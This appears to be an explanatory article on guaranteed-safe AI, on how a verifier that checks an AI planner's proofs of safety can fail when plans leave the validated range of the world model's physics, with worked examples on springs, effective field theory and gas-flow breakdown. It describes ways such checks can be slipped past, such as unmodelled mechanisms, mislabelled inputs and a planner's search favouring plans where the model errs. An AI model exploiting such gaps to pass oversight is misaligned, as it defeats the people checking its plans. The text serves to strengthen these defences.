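# Plans that rely on physics outside a world model's regime of validity: how a checker can detect and handle them

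## Why a proof of safety holds only where the physics in the model holds

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a written requirement. Engineers already apply it to software and aircraft controllers, and some researchers want to apply it to advanced AI. Under their approach, a separate program checks a proof that a plan is safe before the AI system may carry it out. The proof is about a mathematical description of the world, which includes models of things such as materials, fluids and chemical reactions that scientists have tested only under some conditions. An AI system that is good at planning may propose something well outside those conditions, where the models may be wrong. The plan can then cause harm even though the proof contains no errors.

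*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) sets out the general scheme, which has four parts. The planner is the AI system that proposes a plan, and it may be a complete black box. The world model is a mathematical description of the environment, used to predict the plan's consequences. The safety specification formally states which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier checks the plan against the specification, relative to the world model, and produces a quantitative guarantee, either a proof or a bound on the probability of failure.

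The words "relative to the world model" matter a great deal. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of a British research programme, gives a sample specification. It concerns people who come to harm when the AI controller acts and who would have been unharmed had it done nothing. The probability that any such person exists must be below one in ten thousand. Slightly simplified, the formula reads:

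P( for some person v: Harmed(v) in WorldModel(AIController) and not Harmed(v) in WorldModel(DoNothing) ) < 10⁻⁴

WorldModel appears twice in the formula, and every person in the formula is simulated. A verifier that proves the bound proves it for these simulated people, and the result applies to actual people only as far as the model is accurate.

The scheme is attractive because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. Tegmark (2023), in *Provably Safe AI*, points out that a working proof checker can be as short as 350 lines of Python, so humans can trust it without understanding the planner or the proof. But a proof checker verifies only the steps of a deduction. It does not test the premises, which here come from the world model, against reality. The definition from Dalrymple and colleagues requires the world model to cover all future effects that bear on the specification, and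 to err on the side of including too much, but the verifier cannot confirm by inspecting the model alone that the model meets this requirement.

### How much physics a world model contains

The paper ranks world models by how much safety each kind would give if somebody managed to build it.

- Level 0: no world model. The assumptions about the world sit unstated in the training data and the code.
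- Level 1: a trained black-box simulator.
- Level 2: a machine-learned system that generates probabilistic causal models. People can test it by looking at whether it gives enough credence to particular human-made models, for instance from the scientific literature.
- Level 3: probabilistic causal models that human experts have audited in full.
- Level 4: models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws. "Sound" means that the coarse model allows at least everything that the detailed physics allows.
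- Level 5: no world model again, but now because the specification must hold in every possible world.

Level 5 avoids the question of physics because its requirements must hold in every possible world. Such requirements cannot use gravity or the strength of steel, so it is hard to see how they would cover a crane. For physical plans, the ambitious level is Level 4. Tegmark describes its goal as making harm impossible according to the laws of physics, which no AI can break however clever it is.

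Nobody will derive a crane's behaviour from elementary particles, though. Dalrymple and colleagues expect Level 4 to require immense computation, and they suggest building it up from approximate models, in the way that science treats a fluid as made of molecules and molecules as made of atoms. So even at Level 4 the verifier would reason mostly with the approximate fluid equations, material laws and fitted simulators that engineers use.

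### Leaving the regime

A model has a regime of validity, the set of conditions under which its predictions are accurate to within a stated error. For example, the formula F = kx, where F is the force on a spring, x its stretch and k its stiffness, works well for small stretches. It doesn't predict what happens when someone pulls too hard, which is that the metal yields, the spring stays longer than it was, and eventually it straightens out or snaps.

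Suppose a spring has a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, and its maker has tested it up to a stretch of 10 cm. A planner proposes to hang a 30 kg load from it, lowering the load slowly, with 40 cm of clearance above a glass table. The load weighs about 294 newtons, so the model predicts a stretch of 29.4 cm, and the verifier proves that the load will come to rest more than 10 cm above the glass. The proof contains no mistake, but the actual spring yields at some unmeasured point past 10 cm, and the load goes through the table.

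Adding one line, x ≤ 10 cm, would have caught this. The line is a validity condition, a checkable inequality that specifies when the verifier may use a working model. With this condition, the verifier can approve loads only up to about 10 kg.

The overloaded spring is a case of extreme conditions. The object is familiar, but a quantity the model already tracks goes beyond the range in which anyone has tested the law. Temperature, pressure and speed can take a plan outside the model's regime of validity in the same way, and the obvious defence is a limit on the quantity.

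Plans that use new materials are harder to catch. Suppose the planner specifies a spring wound from an alloy that no laboratory has ever made. Someone can still estimate k from similar alloys and use it in the formula. But the 10 cm limit was for the old steel, so the verifier would be checking the wrong limit, even if every number in the plan looked ordinary.

A model can also fail because of unusual mechanisms, meaning physical processes that affect the outcome but that the model does not represent at all. For example, an iron load might hang from a spring above a strong electromagnet. If F in F = kx includes only the weight, the calculated stretch stays below 10 cm however hard the magnet pulls. A limit on x doesn't catch the error, because the verifier applies the limit to the calculated x, which is wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have already broken into formally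 verified computer systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

This matters mostly when plans go beyond the conditions that people have tested. The paper argues that using powerful AI is itself likely to create unprecedented situations, and it advises assuming that conditions will shift away from the tested ones.

### The paper's answer, and the work it creates

In their passage on Level 4, Dalrymple and colleagues briefly argue that current physical theories are completely accurate in certain domains, citing the physicist Sean Carroll. They mention quantum gravity as an effect that appears irrelevant to present AI systems. One can therefore be confident in a verified system, provided that the specification also rules out taking it "beyond the domains where our theories are known to be accurate".

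This stay-in-domain clause adds a second requirement to the proof. The verifier already has to show that every course of events allowed by the world model M is safe. The clause requires it to show also that every such course of events stays within D, the set of conditions in which M is accurate, from beginning to end. If a plan fails this second requirement, M gives no reliable evidence about whether the plan is safe or dangerous.

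A proof can use M to show that the system never leaves D, the region where M is accurate, if the plan starts inside D and the proof follows it forward in time. This seems circular, but it works because M is accurate until the moment of any exit. The proof also needs a margin for M's small errors near the edge of D.

As worded, the clause speaks of "our theories", which in context means fundamental physics. The overstretched spring never leaves the domain of fundamental physics. It leaves the domain of F = kx. So the clause has to apply to each working model in the proof, and that turns one requirement into a series of tasks:

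1. Decide which physics to trust, and up to what limits. Somebody has to justify D before a verifier can use it.
2. Write down a validity condition for every working model that the proof uses.
3. Prove that each step of the plan meets those conditions. A safe end state is not enough if the plan passes through untested conditions on the way.
4. Detect unfamiliar materials and conditions in models that came from fitting data, where there may be no formula for the limits.
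5. Look for mechanisms that the model leaves out. Limits on the model's own variables will not reveal them.
6. Allow for the planner's search. A planner that goes through a million candidates looking for the ones that do best in M will tend to find those where M is wrong in their favour.
7. Decide what to do with a plan that leaves D: refuse it, redesign it, or run a test that extends D.
8. Compare measurements with the model while the plan runs, and switch to a safe fallback when they disagree.

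### Three failures that people confuse

A guarantee can fail for reasons other than bad physics, and the remedies differ. In the simplest case, the proof is wrong because the verifier accepts an invalid step. A small checker that many people have inspected is a good defence against that.

A proof of safety can also fail because a fact about the starting state is wrong. In the spring case, the physics and the deduction could both be correct, but the load labelled "9 kg" could weigh 30 kg. In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues give the less trivial example of whether a molecule is toxic to humans. This depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physical law, so even a perfect model of the dynamics would be insufficient for safety. They propose inferring the missing facts from observation and being conservative about what remains uncertain. For the load, that would mean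 weighing it or proving the plan safe for every weight it might plausibly have.

An exact weight and a perfect proof do not help when the model is used outside its regime, because F = kx is still wrong at 29 cm. Wrong data can also make the checker miss that a plan leaves the regime. A load mislabelled as 9 kg has a calculated stretch of 8.8 cm, so it passes the check x ≤ 10 cm, but its true weight overstretches the spring.

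*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a critique on the Alignment Forum, argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete symbolic rule sets, and that even with the rules, it would be very hard to get sufficiently accurate data about initial conditions. The objection about rules seems much stronger for biology than for the mechanics of a spring. The data problem applies everywhere, and better physics would not solve it.

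### Has the difficulty only moved?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained the Python testing library Hypothesis, makes the general objection in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He distinguishes the properties one wants, the specification, the implementation and the underlying reality, and says each gap between them is a substantial difficulty for formal methods. He adds that reality is partly unknown as well as complicated. He says that with the combination of world model, specification and verifier, "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to convince him that the world model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather people spent the time on threat modelling directly, asking what they are worried about and why it would or would not happen.

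He is speaking for himself, and he wants formal verification in the portfolio. One of his other arguments, that the weights of even a small AI model are far too large for verification tools, does not apply to a verifier that checks each plan without examining the planner. His example from biology does apply to world models. He takes Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro to propose that DNA synthesis machines should prove their products safe for humans, and replies that this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The guaranteed-safe paper lists a narrower task among its easy early wins, a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This task requires little biology because the synthesiser only has to block a list of known sequences, whereas proving an arbitrary new sequence harmless requires nearly all of biology.

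Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to a closely related objection, that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough.

A model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, then a plan with a proof of safety is safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over a thousand steps, this bound is about 37 per cent if ε is one in a thousand, and 99.9 per cent if ε is one in a million. This correction is sensible inside the model's regime of validity. Outside it, engineers have no data from which to estimate ε, because they estimate model error by comparing predictions with experiments, and they have made those comparisons only within the model's validation domain (the conditions the experiments covered).

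They also argue that an AI system that could reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans would show that accurate world models are possible. That may be true, but the accurate model might exist only inside the planner, in a form that no human can audit, in which case it would not help the verifier.

The last reply is the best of them. Every strategy for safe AI rests on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and in a world model they are at least written down. Threat modelling has the same weakness, since a list of threats leaves out whatever nobody thought of. So Hatfield-Dodds is right that the difficulty has moved, but how much easier it is to handle now depends on how the model fails. For extreme conditions it is clearly easier, because a person can dispute "this law holds up to 10 cm" and a machine can check it. For a missing mechanism the gain is much smaller, because people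 tend to forget to state assumptions such as that no magnet is nearby.

### The ARIA programme after its 2026 thesis

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is backing a programme to build such a system, Safeguarded AI, with £59 million, though the programme has turned away from physical plans for now. In his original thesis, Dalrymple, then the programme's director, planned a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only with a proof of safety relative to world models that teams of humans had audited. He kept the regime problem small by choosing applications that were "known in principle", with a solid scientific consensus and measurable phenomena, so that the difficulty lay mainly in the number of moving parts. These criteria allow for balancing an electricity grid but rule out a machine made from an untested alloy.

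In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained why the agency had cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme. Frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought many of the abilities that part was meant to develop would soon arrive anyway. The toolkit would now cover software and hardware verification as well as the control of physical systems.

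In May 2026, Nora Ammann, the new director, completed the programme's change of direction with version 2.0 of its thesis, *Safeguarded AI*. The programme has moved £18 million from machine learning to tools, and she thinks a timely international consensus on gatekeepers is less likely than before. The programme will start with cybersecurity and move on to systems that act on the physical world as the tools mature. For scientific models with uncertain causal structure, such as those of climate or epidemics, she writes that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. This would be a considerably weaker guarantee, since a consistent model can still be wrong about the world.

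ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page lists eight cybersecurity projects sharing £22 million. ARIA has dropped its planned second funding round for physical applications, though the first-round projects will run to completion. The programme ends in late 2027, and Ammann leaves open whether there will be another call for applications before then.

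## Which physics can be trusted, and how far

Dalrymple and colleagues take their confidence in physics from Sean Carroll, who argues in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021) that physicists already know all the fundamental laws that matter in everyday conditions. One reason to doubt this is that successful theories have failed before in places where nobody expected it. Newton's law of gravity gives slightly the wrong orbit for Mercury, and nothing in the law indicates where it will fail. Carroll thinks today's fundamental theories give a better indication of where they will fail, because they are effective field theories.

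### Theories with a cutoff

A field is a quantity, such as the strength of an electric force, that has a value at every point in space. In quantum field theory, particles are the smallest ripples in such fields. An effective field theory is a quantum field theory with a cutoff, an energy above which physicists don't claim it is right. Heavier particles may exist above the cutoff, or space may be grainy. Any such physics shifts some constants, which physicists measure anyway, and otherwise affects low-energy events only through correction terms that shrink as a power of the ratio of the event's energy to the cutoff.

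Enrico Fermi's theory of the weak force, from the 1930s, makes a good worked example. The weak force causes some kinds of radioactivity, such as the decay of a neutron into a proton, an electron and an antineutrino. Fermi treated the four particles as meeting at a single point. Physicists later found that a heavy particle, the W boson, passes between them. Its mass M is equivalent to about 80 GeV. (An electronvolt, or eV, is the energy an electron gains from a one-volt battery, and a GeV is a billion of them.) If E is the energy passing through the W, the later theory contains the factor 1/(M² − E²), where Fermi's has just 1/M². The two are related by

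1/(M² − E²) = (1/M²) × (1 + E²/M² + E⁴/M⁴ + …)

Fermi's theory keeps only the 1 in the bracket, so the first neglected term is (E/80 GeV)². Radioactive decay typically involves energies of about a thousandth of a GeV, which makes this term about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. At 40 GeV it is 0.25, and the later terms bring the total correction to a third. At 80 GeV the series breaks down, and real collisions produce W bosons, which Fermi's theory doesn't contain. A verifier that can accept an error of about 1 per cent can use Fermi's theory up to 8 GeV.

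Even without knowing about the W boson, physicists could have worked out roughly where Fermi's theory of the weak force must fail. The measured strength of the force in the theory is about 1.17 × 10⁻⁵ per GeV², and one over the square root of this number is about 290 GeV. Far enough above that energy, the theory gives probabilities greater than one. Newton's law contains no comparable sign of where it fails. However, the W was found at 80 GeV, well below 290 GeV, so the estimate from Fermi's theory is only an upper bound, and experiments are needed to find a limit that a verifier can trust.

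### Carroll's argument

Carroll defends the Core Theory, which combines the Standard Model of particle physics with Einstein's general relativity for weak gravity.

1. At everyday energies, the world follows some effective field theory.
2. The Core Theory is an effective field theory, and it agrees with all the experiments that physicists have done in everyday conditions.
3. It could be incomplete in only two ways: the known particles behave differently from what it predicts, or there are unknown particles and forces.
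4. Different behaviour would require corrections far larger than such theories normally have, and experiments limit them too.
5. Experiments also show that any unknown particles must be too heavy, too weakly interacting or too rare to matter.

An argument by the physicist Steven Weinberg supports step 1. He assumed that quantum mechanics and relativity hold, that distant experiments do not affect each other, and that the low-energy world contains things that behave like particles. Under these assumptions, low-energy physics should look like a quantum field theory whether the underlying physics is strings, discrete spacetime or something nobody has thought of. Weinberg called this a "folk theorem" because it lacks a rigorous proof. Carroll adds that the explicit arguments fail for very strong fields, such as those around black holes.

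He puts the cutoff of the Core Theory at 10¹¹ eV, or 100 GeV. Proton collisions at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) reach about 10¹³ eV, but many smaller particles share that energy, and he considers 10¹¹ eV a reasonable figure for individual collisions between them. He defines everyday conditions generously, as anything up to 10⁹ eV per particle, which includes the nuclear reactions inside the Sun.

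Step 4 depends on the size of the correction terms. In a simple theory with one field φ and cutoff Λ, they look like c₅φ⁵/Λ and c₆φ⁶/Λ², where c₅ and c₆ are plain numbers. Carroll expects these numbers to be around one. A correction proportional to E/Λ would then be about 1 per cent at 10⁹ eV, and a few parts in 10¹¹ for a chemical bond. To disturb chemistry, its coefficient would have to be in the tens of billions. Carroll admits that his expectation of values around one deserves more philosophical scrutiny than he gives it, but it holds where physicists know the more detailed theory and can calculate the numbers.

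### Why light unknown particles are excluded

Heavy particles are easy to dismiss because making them takes so much energy. Light ones take little energy to make, so Carroll's argument against them instead uses crossing symmetry, a property of quantum field theory. If an unknown particle X can bounce off an electron, the mathematics that describes the bounce also determines how often an electron and its antiparticle, the positron, annihilate each other and produce an X and an anti-X. So if X affects ordinary matter noticeably, colliders should be able to make it.

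An X without electric charge would leave no track in a detector, but physicists can find it indirectly. The Z boson decays faster the more kinds of particle it can decay into. Experimenters at an earlier collider in the LHC's tunnel measured its decay and expressed the result as a number of kinds of neutrino. They got 2.9840 ± 0.0082, close to the three kinds already known. Carroll concludes that no unknown particle lighter than about 4 × 10¹⁰ eV interacts with matter as strongly as neutrinos do. Neutrinos barely affect daily life, because of the roughly 10²¹ that pass through a person in a lifetime, only about one interacts with the body.

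Some heavy particles could also be left over from the early universe. If each had a mass of 10¹² eV, there could be at most about one in every three litres of space, because more than that would outweigh all the dark matter.

A very light particle might interact too weakly for any collider to detect, yet enormous numbers of them could add up to a force that matters, as happens with gravity. Physicists search for such forces by measuring the pull between objects of different chemical composition. At distances above a tenth of a millimetre, any new force must be weaker than gravity. At a thousandth of a millimetre, it could be a billion times stronger than gravity, which is still only 10⁻²⁷ of the electromagnetic force.

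### What Carroll concedes

Carroll does not claim to have a proof, that physicists understand dark matter, or that knowing the particles helps much with psychology or economics. He also lists ways the argument could fail. Quantum measurement outcomes might follow a hidden pattern instead of being random, or the world might not be entirely physical.

The most relevant of Carroll's loopholes for a plan checker is a force that depends on how particles are arranged. In an effective field theory, the field around an object is the sum of the fields of its particles. Without that rule, the same electrons, protons and neutrons might produce a new force in a brain but not in a cantaloupe. Carroll is not aware of any careful investigation of this, and sees little motivation for one. A planner that designs new materials arranges known particles in new ways, so trusting the Core Theory for those materials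 means assuming that arrangement creates no new forces. That seems reasonable, given how precisely physicists have tested locality elsewhere, but the world model should include it as an assumption.

The argument may also be circular, because the cutoff shows where the theory applies only if effective field theory is the right framework, which a sceptic may doubt. Carroll accepts that his reasons are good but not conclusive. Nobody knows the probability that step 1 is false, so a verifier's guarantee of a failure rate below one in ten thousand has to be conditional on step 1 being true.

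### How far a plan would have to go

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that physics has no complete set of symbolic rules. In the 2024 comments on it, Omohundro replied that the fundamental laws do have a complete formal description, citing Carroll. He expects a powerful AI to look for flaws in accepted physics, but says it would have to reach energies above 10¹¹ eV or create something like a black hole to find them. He thinks people can calculate how much time and energy this would take and restrict the capabilities involved.

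The table compares energies per particle with the cutoff. The two figures for heat are temperature times Boltzmann's constant, and the others come from Carroll.

| Situation | Energy per particle (eV) | Share of the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Proton in a speeding bullet | 0.01 | 10⁻¹³ |
| Heat at room temperature | 0.025 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Heat in a furnace at 3,000 kelvin | 0.26 | 2.6 × 10⁻¹² |
| Bond between two carbon atoms | 3.6 | 3.6 × 10⁻¹¹ |
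| Fusion of deuterium and tritium | 1.8 × 10⁷ | 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Upper limit of everyday conditions | 10⁹ | 0.01 |
| Two protons colliding at the LHC | 10¹³ | 100, shared among many particles |

Even in a fusion reactor, the energy per particle is more than 5,000 times smaller than the cutoff. Capping a plan's total energy would be no use as a check, because the cutoff is only 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ joules, which a one-milligram grain of sand gains by falling less than two millimetres. Concentrating that energy in a single particle is hard. A proton would have to pass through a hundred billion volts in total, and the accelerators that can do this are very large (the LHC's ring is 27 kilometres long). So the verifier should limit the energy per particle and treat any powerful accelerator in a plan as a warning.

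Strong gravity is even easier to rule out. The usual measure is GM/(rc²), where G is the gravitational constant, M the mass of an object, r its radius and c the speed of light. It is about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ at the Earth's surface and 0.5 at the edge of a non-rotating black hole. A planner with a thousand tonnes of material would have to squeeze it into a ball about a hundred thousand times smaller than a proton to reach 0.1.

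One commenter objected, correctly, that high energies occur naturally all the time in cosmic rays. The most energetic one mentioned in the discussion, from 1991, had 3.2 × 10²⁰ eV. Only part of that energy is available to the collision, because most of it carries the debris forward. When a proton of energy E hits a proton at rest, the available energy is √(2Em), where m is the proton's mass of 9.4 × 10⁸ eV. For the 1991 particle, this is about 8 × 10¹⁴ eV, dozens of times what the LHC reaches. A cosmic ray needs only about 5 × 10¹² eV for the available energy to pass the cutoff, and such particles hit the atmosphere constantly. But the energy soon spreads over a shower of familiar particles, and as Omohundro answered, it would be extremely difficult for an adversary to produce such rays on purpose. A verifier can treat them, like lightning, as an outside disturbance whose usual effects people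 have measured.

The same commenter brought up dark matter and dark energy, which do not seem to need high energies. Omohundro answered that neither has a measurable effect on systems on Earth. His answer fits the limits on unknown particles described above.

The interaction of gravity with quantum theory is less mysterious than the commenter suggested. The commenter gave it as an example of physics that nobody understands, and also offered to bet that some common experience depends on such physics. *Quantum Gravity at Low Energies* (2021) reviews problems in astrophysics and cosmology that physicists can only analyse by using both theories together. It uses semiclassical gravity, in which gravity responds to the average energy and momentum of quantum matter, as a common framework for these problems. The framework has limitations, and the paper also discusses evidence for a fuller quantum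 theory and presents that theory for low energies. The serious gap is at extreme energies and in very strong gravity.

### What nobody can compute

The commenter's much stronger objection is that nobody can calculate what the Core Theory predicts for turbulence, or for most of what happens in a factory, so nobody would know if it were wrong there. The commenter added that people often notice a theory's errors only once they have a better theory to compare it with.

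A second commenter, who has worked on molecular simulation, defended the Core Theory. Physicists get from quantum fields to chemistry, and from chemistry to fluids and solids, by a series of approximations, and they know what each one leaves out and why. For example, simulations of freezing water leave out the gravity between molecules because the gravitational energy of two neighbouring molecules is around 10⁻³³ eV, while the bond between them is about 0.2 eV. The commenter added that a new effect in large collections of atoms would almost certainly show up in precision measurements of single atoms, and these agree with theory extremely well.

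The sceptic replied that the approximations differ between applications, and that engineers often skip the derivation and measure what they need. Engineers also overbuild, partly to suppress effects they cannot model. Someone who knew quantum field theory perfectly but had never seen water freeze could not predict the forms of ice that appear under high pressure.

Both commenters seem right, because they are defending different claims. The second commenter claimed that an impossibly powerful computer, given only the Core Theory, would correctly predict the freezing point of water. That is very plausible, but a verifier has no such computer. By the commenter's own rough estimate, direct simulation from quarks could handle about two protons or neutrons at the time of the discussion, and a single oxygen nucleus has sixteen. Even the defender of the Core Theory probably agreed with the sceptic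 about formal verification.

Omohundro pointed out that a proof does not always require a simulation. For a weight bouncing on an ideal spring, a proof that the total energy stays constant limits the motion for all time. If the spring from the previous section, with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, lies on a frictionless table with a weight attached and 5 joules of energy, it can never stretch more than 10 cm. But this proof assumes F = kx, so it fails if the metal yields.

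A verifier can trust conservation of energy and can sometimes use it without a model of the material. A 30 kg load hanging from a spring, 40 cm above a glass table, can gain at most about 118 joules from gravity before it hits the table, whatever the spring is made of. If the table can withstand 118 joules, the verifier doesn't need to model the spring. Bounds like this are crude, and the verifier has to know every source of energy involved, including any magnet. But where they are good enough, they are more trustworthy than anything derived from a material law.

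### Known laws, wrong models

The failures in the previous section all occur well within the Core Theory's range of validity. When a spring yields, layers of atoms slide past one another at energies of a few electronvolts per atom. An untested alloy consists of the same electrons and nuclei as any other metal, and the electromagnet under the iron load works by nineteenth-century physics. Even exploding TNT releases only about 10 eV per molecule, one ten-billionth of the cutoff.

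So the stay-in-domain clause needs two kinds of check, one for fundamental physics and one for working models. For fundamental physics, limits on energy per particle and on gravity cover nearly everything, and almost no plan will come near either. Ordinary plans are much more likely to violate the conditions under which a working model holds, by using a little more weight or heat than the model allows, or a different metal.

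A model can be wrong even when the laws behind it are right. Density functional theory is a standard method for calculating the properties of materials from quantum mechanics. For decades it was nearly the only practical way to calculate a semiconductor's band gap, the energy an electron needs before it can carry current. Researchers knew that its answers were consistently too small because of an approximation in the method, rather than a fault in quantum mechanics. A checker could correct for this error in silicon, where people have measured it. For a semiconductor that nobody has made, the checker would have to assume that the error is similar.

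A model's limits are easier to find if the model was derived from a more detailed theory. People can then often calculate the size of the first neglected term, such as (E/80 GeV)² in Fermi's theory, and turn it into a validity condition. The spring's 10 cm limit, by contrast, is where its maker stopped testing, and no formula gives the point at which the metal yields.

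## Writing down the conditions under which each model holds

A verifier can check a limit only if somebody has written it down in terms of quantities that the plan specifies or the world model calculates. For each working model, this takes four steps:

1. List the model's assumptions. For F = kx, these include that the metal springs back fully, that it is the steel the maker tested, and that the spring is near room temperature.
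2. Turn each assumption into something a program can check, usually an inequality. "The metal springs back fully" becomes x ≤ 10 cm.
3. Attach the experiments or calculations that support the threshold.
4. State how large the error can be while the conditions hold, and in which output.

The assumption about the steel can't be written naturally as an inequality, so the verifier has to compare the material named in the plan with the one in the maker's test report and reject the model if they differ. This check would have caught the spring made from an untested alloy.

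A safety proof needs the error, which is easy to forget. If the true stretch can exceed the prediction by 1 per cent, the verifier must add 1 per cent to every predicted stretch before comparing it with the distance to the table.

The four entries here each give one condition for a model, though a full record would give several. The error figure for the spring model is invented, and the other figures are rough calculations.

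| Working model | Assumption | Validity condition | Support for the threshold | Error inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F = kx for one spring | The metal springs back fully | x ≤ 10 cm | The maker's pull tests | 1% in stretch |
| Fermi's theory of the weak force | The energy is far below the W boson's mass | E ≤ 8 GeV | The measured mass of the W and the later theory | 1% in the strength of the force |
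| Fluid equations for air in a narrow channel | Air touching the walls does not move | Mean free path ≤ 0.0017 × channel width | The slip calculation below | 1% in flow rate |
| Air as a perfect gas | Heat does not make the molecules vibrate or break up | Temperature ≤ 600 kelvin | Measured heat capacities of air | 2% in the ratio of specific heats |

### The Knudsen number

Engineers usually calculate gas flow with the Navier–Stokes equations, which treat a gas as a continuous fluid. A gas is really a crowd of molecules, but the equations work well if the molecules collide often enough to share their energy and momentum with their neighbours. The average distance a molecule travels between collisions is the mean free path, λ. Dividing it by the size L of the object gives the Knudsen number:

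Kn = λ/L

*Predicting continuum breakdown with deep neural networks* (2022) gives the usual four bands. The altitudes in the table were calculated for a vehicle one metre across, using a standard model of the atmosphere.

| Regime | Knudsen number | Suitable model | Altitude for a 1-metre vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuum | Below 0.001 | Fluid equations, with the gas at rest against the surface | Below about 70 km |
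| Slip | 0.001 to 0.1 | Fluid equations, with the gas sliding along the surface | About 70 to 98 km |
| Transitional | 0.1 to 10 | Simulation of colliding molecules | About 98 to 130 km |
| Free molecular | Above 10 | Molecules that hit the vehicle but rarely each other | Above about 130 km |

At 100 km the mean free path is about 14 cm, so the vehicle's Knudsen number is 0.14, just inside the transitional band. At sea level the mean free path is only about 0.068 micrometres, but a channel one micrometre wide still has a Knudsen number of 0.068, which is in the slip band. A verifier that only checked for thin air would therefore miss the channel. *Breakdown parameter for kinetic modeling of multiscale gas flows* uses the same bands for microscopic devices, where gas can be in different regimes in different parts of one device.

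For the channel, it is possible to calculate how wrong the ordinary equations are. They assume that gas touching a wall is at rest. In the slip regime, the gas at the wall moves at a speed of roughly λ times the rate at which the speed increases away from the wall. For steady flow between two flat walls, this multiplies the flow rate by

1 + 6 Kn

With Kn = 0.068, the factor is about 1.41, so the ordinary equations give a flow rate 29 per cent too low. This error is safe if the channel carries coolant, but dangerous if the channel is a crack in a container of poisonous gas, because more gas escapes than the verifier calculated. Keeping the error below 1 per cent requires Kn ≤ 0.0017, which at sea level means a channel at least 40 micrometres wide.

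The boundaries between the bands are conventions. *Physics of Meteor Generated Shock Waves in the Earth's Atmosphere* (2018) puts the failure of the fluid equations at around Kn = 0.01, ten times the boundary in the table. Either figure can be reasonable, depending on the purpose. At Kn = 0.01 the predicted flow rate in the channel is off by about 6 per cent, which may be fine for a ventilation duct but unacceptable for a medical device. The record therefore needs to give the size of the error as well as the threshold.

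### Finding the places where the equations fail

A single Knudsen number for the whole vehicle can also be tiny even though the fluid equations fail in part of the flow. They can fail in the shock wave in front of a fast vehicle, for example, because the air's density and temperature jump there within only a few mean free paths.

Engineers therefore calculate a gradient-length local Knudsen number at each point of the flow:

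Kn_GLL = λ × |dQ/dx| / Q

Here Q is a property of the gas such as its density, temperature or speed, and |dQ/dx| is how quickly Q changes with distance. Kn_GLL is the fraction by which Q changes over one mean free path. If the gas is at 300 kelvin and the temperature rises by 15 kelvin per mean free path, Kn_GLL is 0.05.

Boyd (2003), in *Predicting Breakdown of the Continuum Equations Under Rarefied Flow Conditions*, explains where the usual threshold of 0.05 came from. Graeme Bird had proposed a test for expanding gases that compares how quickly moving gas thins out with how often its molecules collide. It worked for jets but missed the failure next to a vehicle's surface, where the gas hardly moves. Boyd, Chen and Candler (1995), in *Predicting Failure of the Continuum Fluid Equations in Transitional Hypersonic Flows*, had also studied when the fluid equations break down. The new test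 came from comparing fluid calculations of flow over a blunt body with simulations that follow individual particles. The fluid equations failed where the test's value was above 0.05.

A program can apply this test to its own results. *Accuracy and Performance Evaluation of Low Density Internal and External Flow Predictions* (2024) describes a method in which the program first solves the fluid equations everywhere, then calculates the local Knudsen numbers for density, temperature and speed. Where the largest of these is too high, the program switches to a particle simulation. Particle simulations are accurate in thin gases but much slower, so the method limits them to these regions.

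The test can flag large areas. *Direct molecular gas dynamics simulations of re-entry vehicles via the Boltzmann equation* (2023) finds local values of nearly 0.5 in the shock ahead of a re-entry capsule, nearly ten times the threshold of 0.05. A single action in a plan can also push a flow out of the continuum regime. *Kinetic study of Reaction-Control-Jet Interference in Rarefied Hypersonic Crossflow* (2026) simulates a small steering jet that fires from a plate into fast, thin air. The local value stays below the threshold almost everywhere when the jet is off, but firing the jet raises it to ten to a hundred times the threshold near the nozzle, even in the densest air the study considers. A verifier that checked the altitude and the vehicle's size, but not whether the jet fires, would approve the wrong model.

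A high value does not prove that the answer is wrong, though. *Control of deterministic breakdown to turbulence of hypersonic boundary layer* (2026) compares the mean free path with the size of the smallest eddies and finds a ratio of up to 0.29 in a narrow region near a wall. The paper still predicts little effect on its turbulence statistics, because earlier particle simulations of a different flow, with ratios of up to about 0.2, produced nearly the same statistics as the fluid equations. This seems plausible, but a comparison for the flow being checked would give a verifier better evidence. *A two-temperature gas-kinetic scheme for hypersonic nonequilibrium flow computations* (2026) cites stricter guidelines, under which gas can be assumed to be at rest against a wall only below a local value of 0.01, and the fluid equations need replacing altogether above 0.1.

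The test can also miss a real failure, which is more worrying. Boyd compared the two kinds of simulation for shocks in argon. At 1.55 times the speed of sound (Mach 1.55), they roughly agreed, and the local Knudsen number only slightly exceeded its threshold. At Mach 10, the fluid equations made the shock much too thin. In the fluid solution, the gas didn't change until about five mean free paths before the centre of the shock, but in the particle simulation it changed earlier. Where only the particle simulation showed a change, the gradients in the fluid solution were zero, so the local Knudsen number was zero too and the test gave no warning.

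Boyd suggests starting from the particle simulation instead. If the fluid equations hold in a one-dimensional flow, one component of the heat flow must be exactly three times another. A particle simulation calculates both without assuming the fluid equations, so the ratio shows where it is safe to switch to them. His results were promising, but the check requires running the slow simulation in the doubtful region. A verifier could take a precaution that needs less computation and extend every flagged region several mean free paths upstream.

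### Models that fail without warning

A checker can usually tell from a solution to the fluid equations whether they have failed. The equations are valid only where the gas changes little over a mean free path, and the solution shows how much it changes over that distance.

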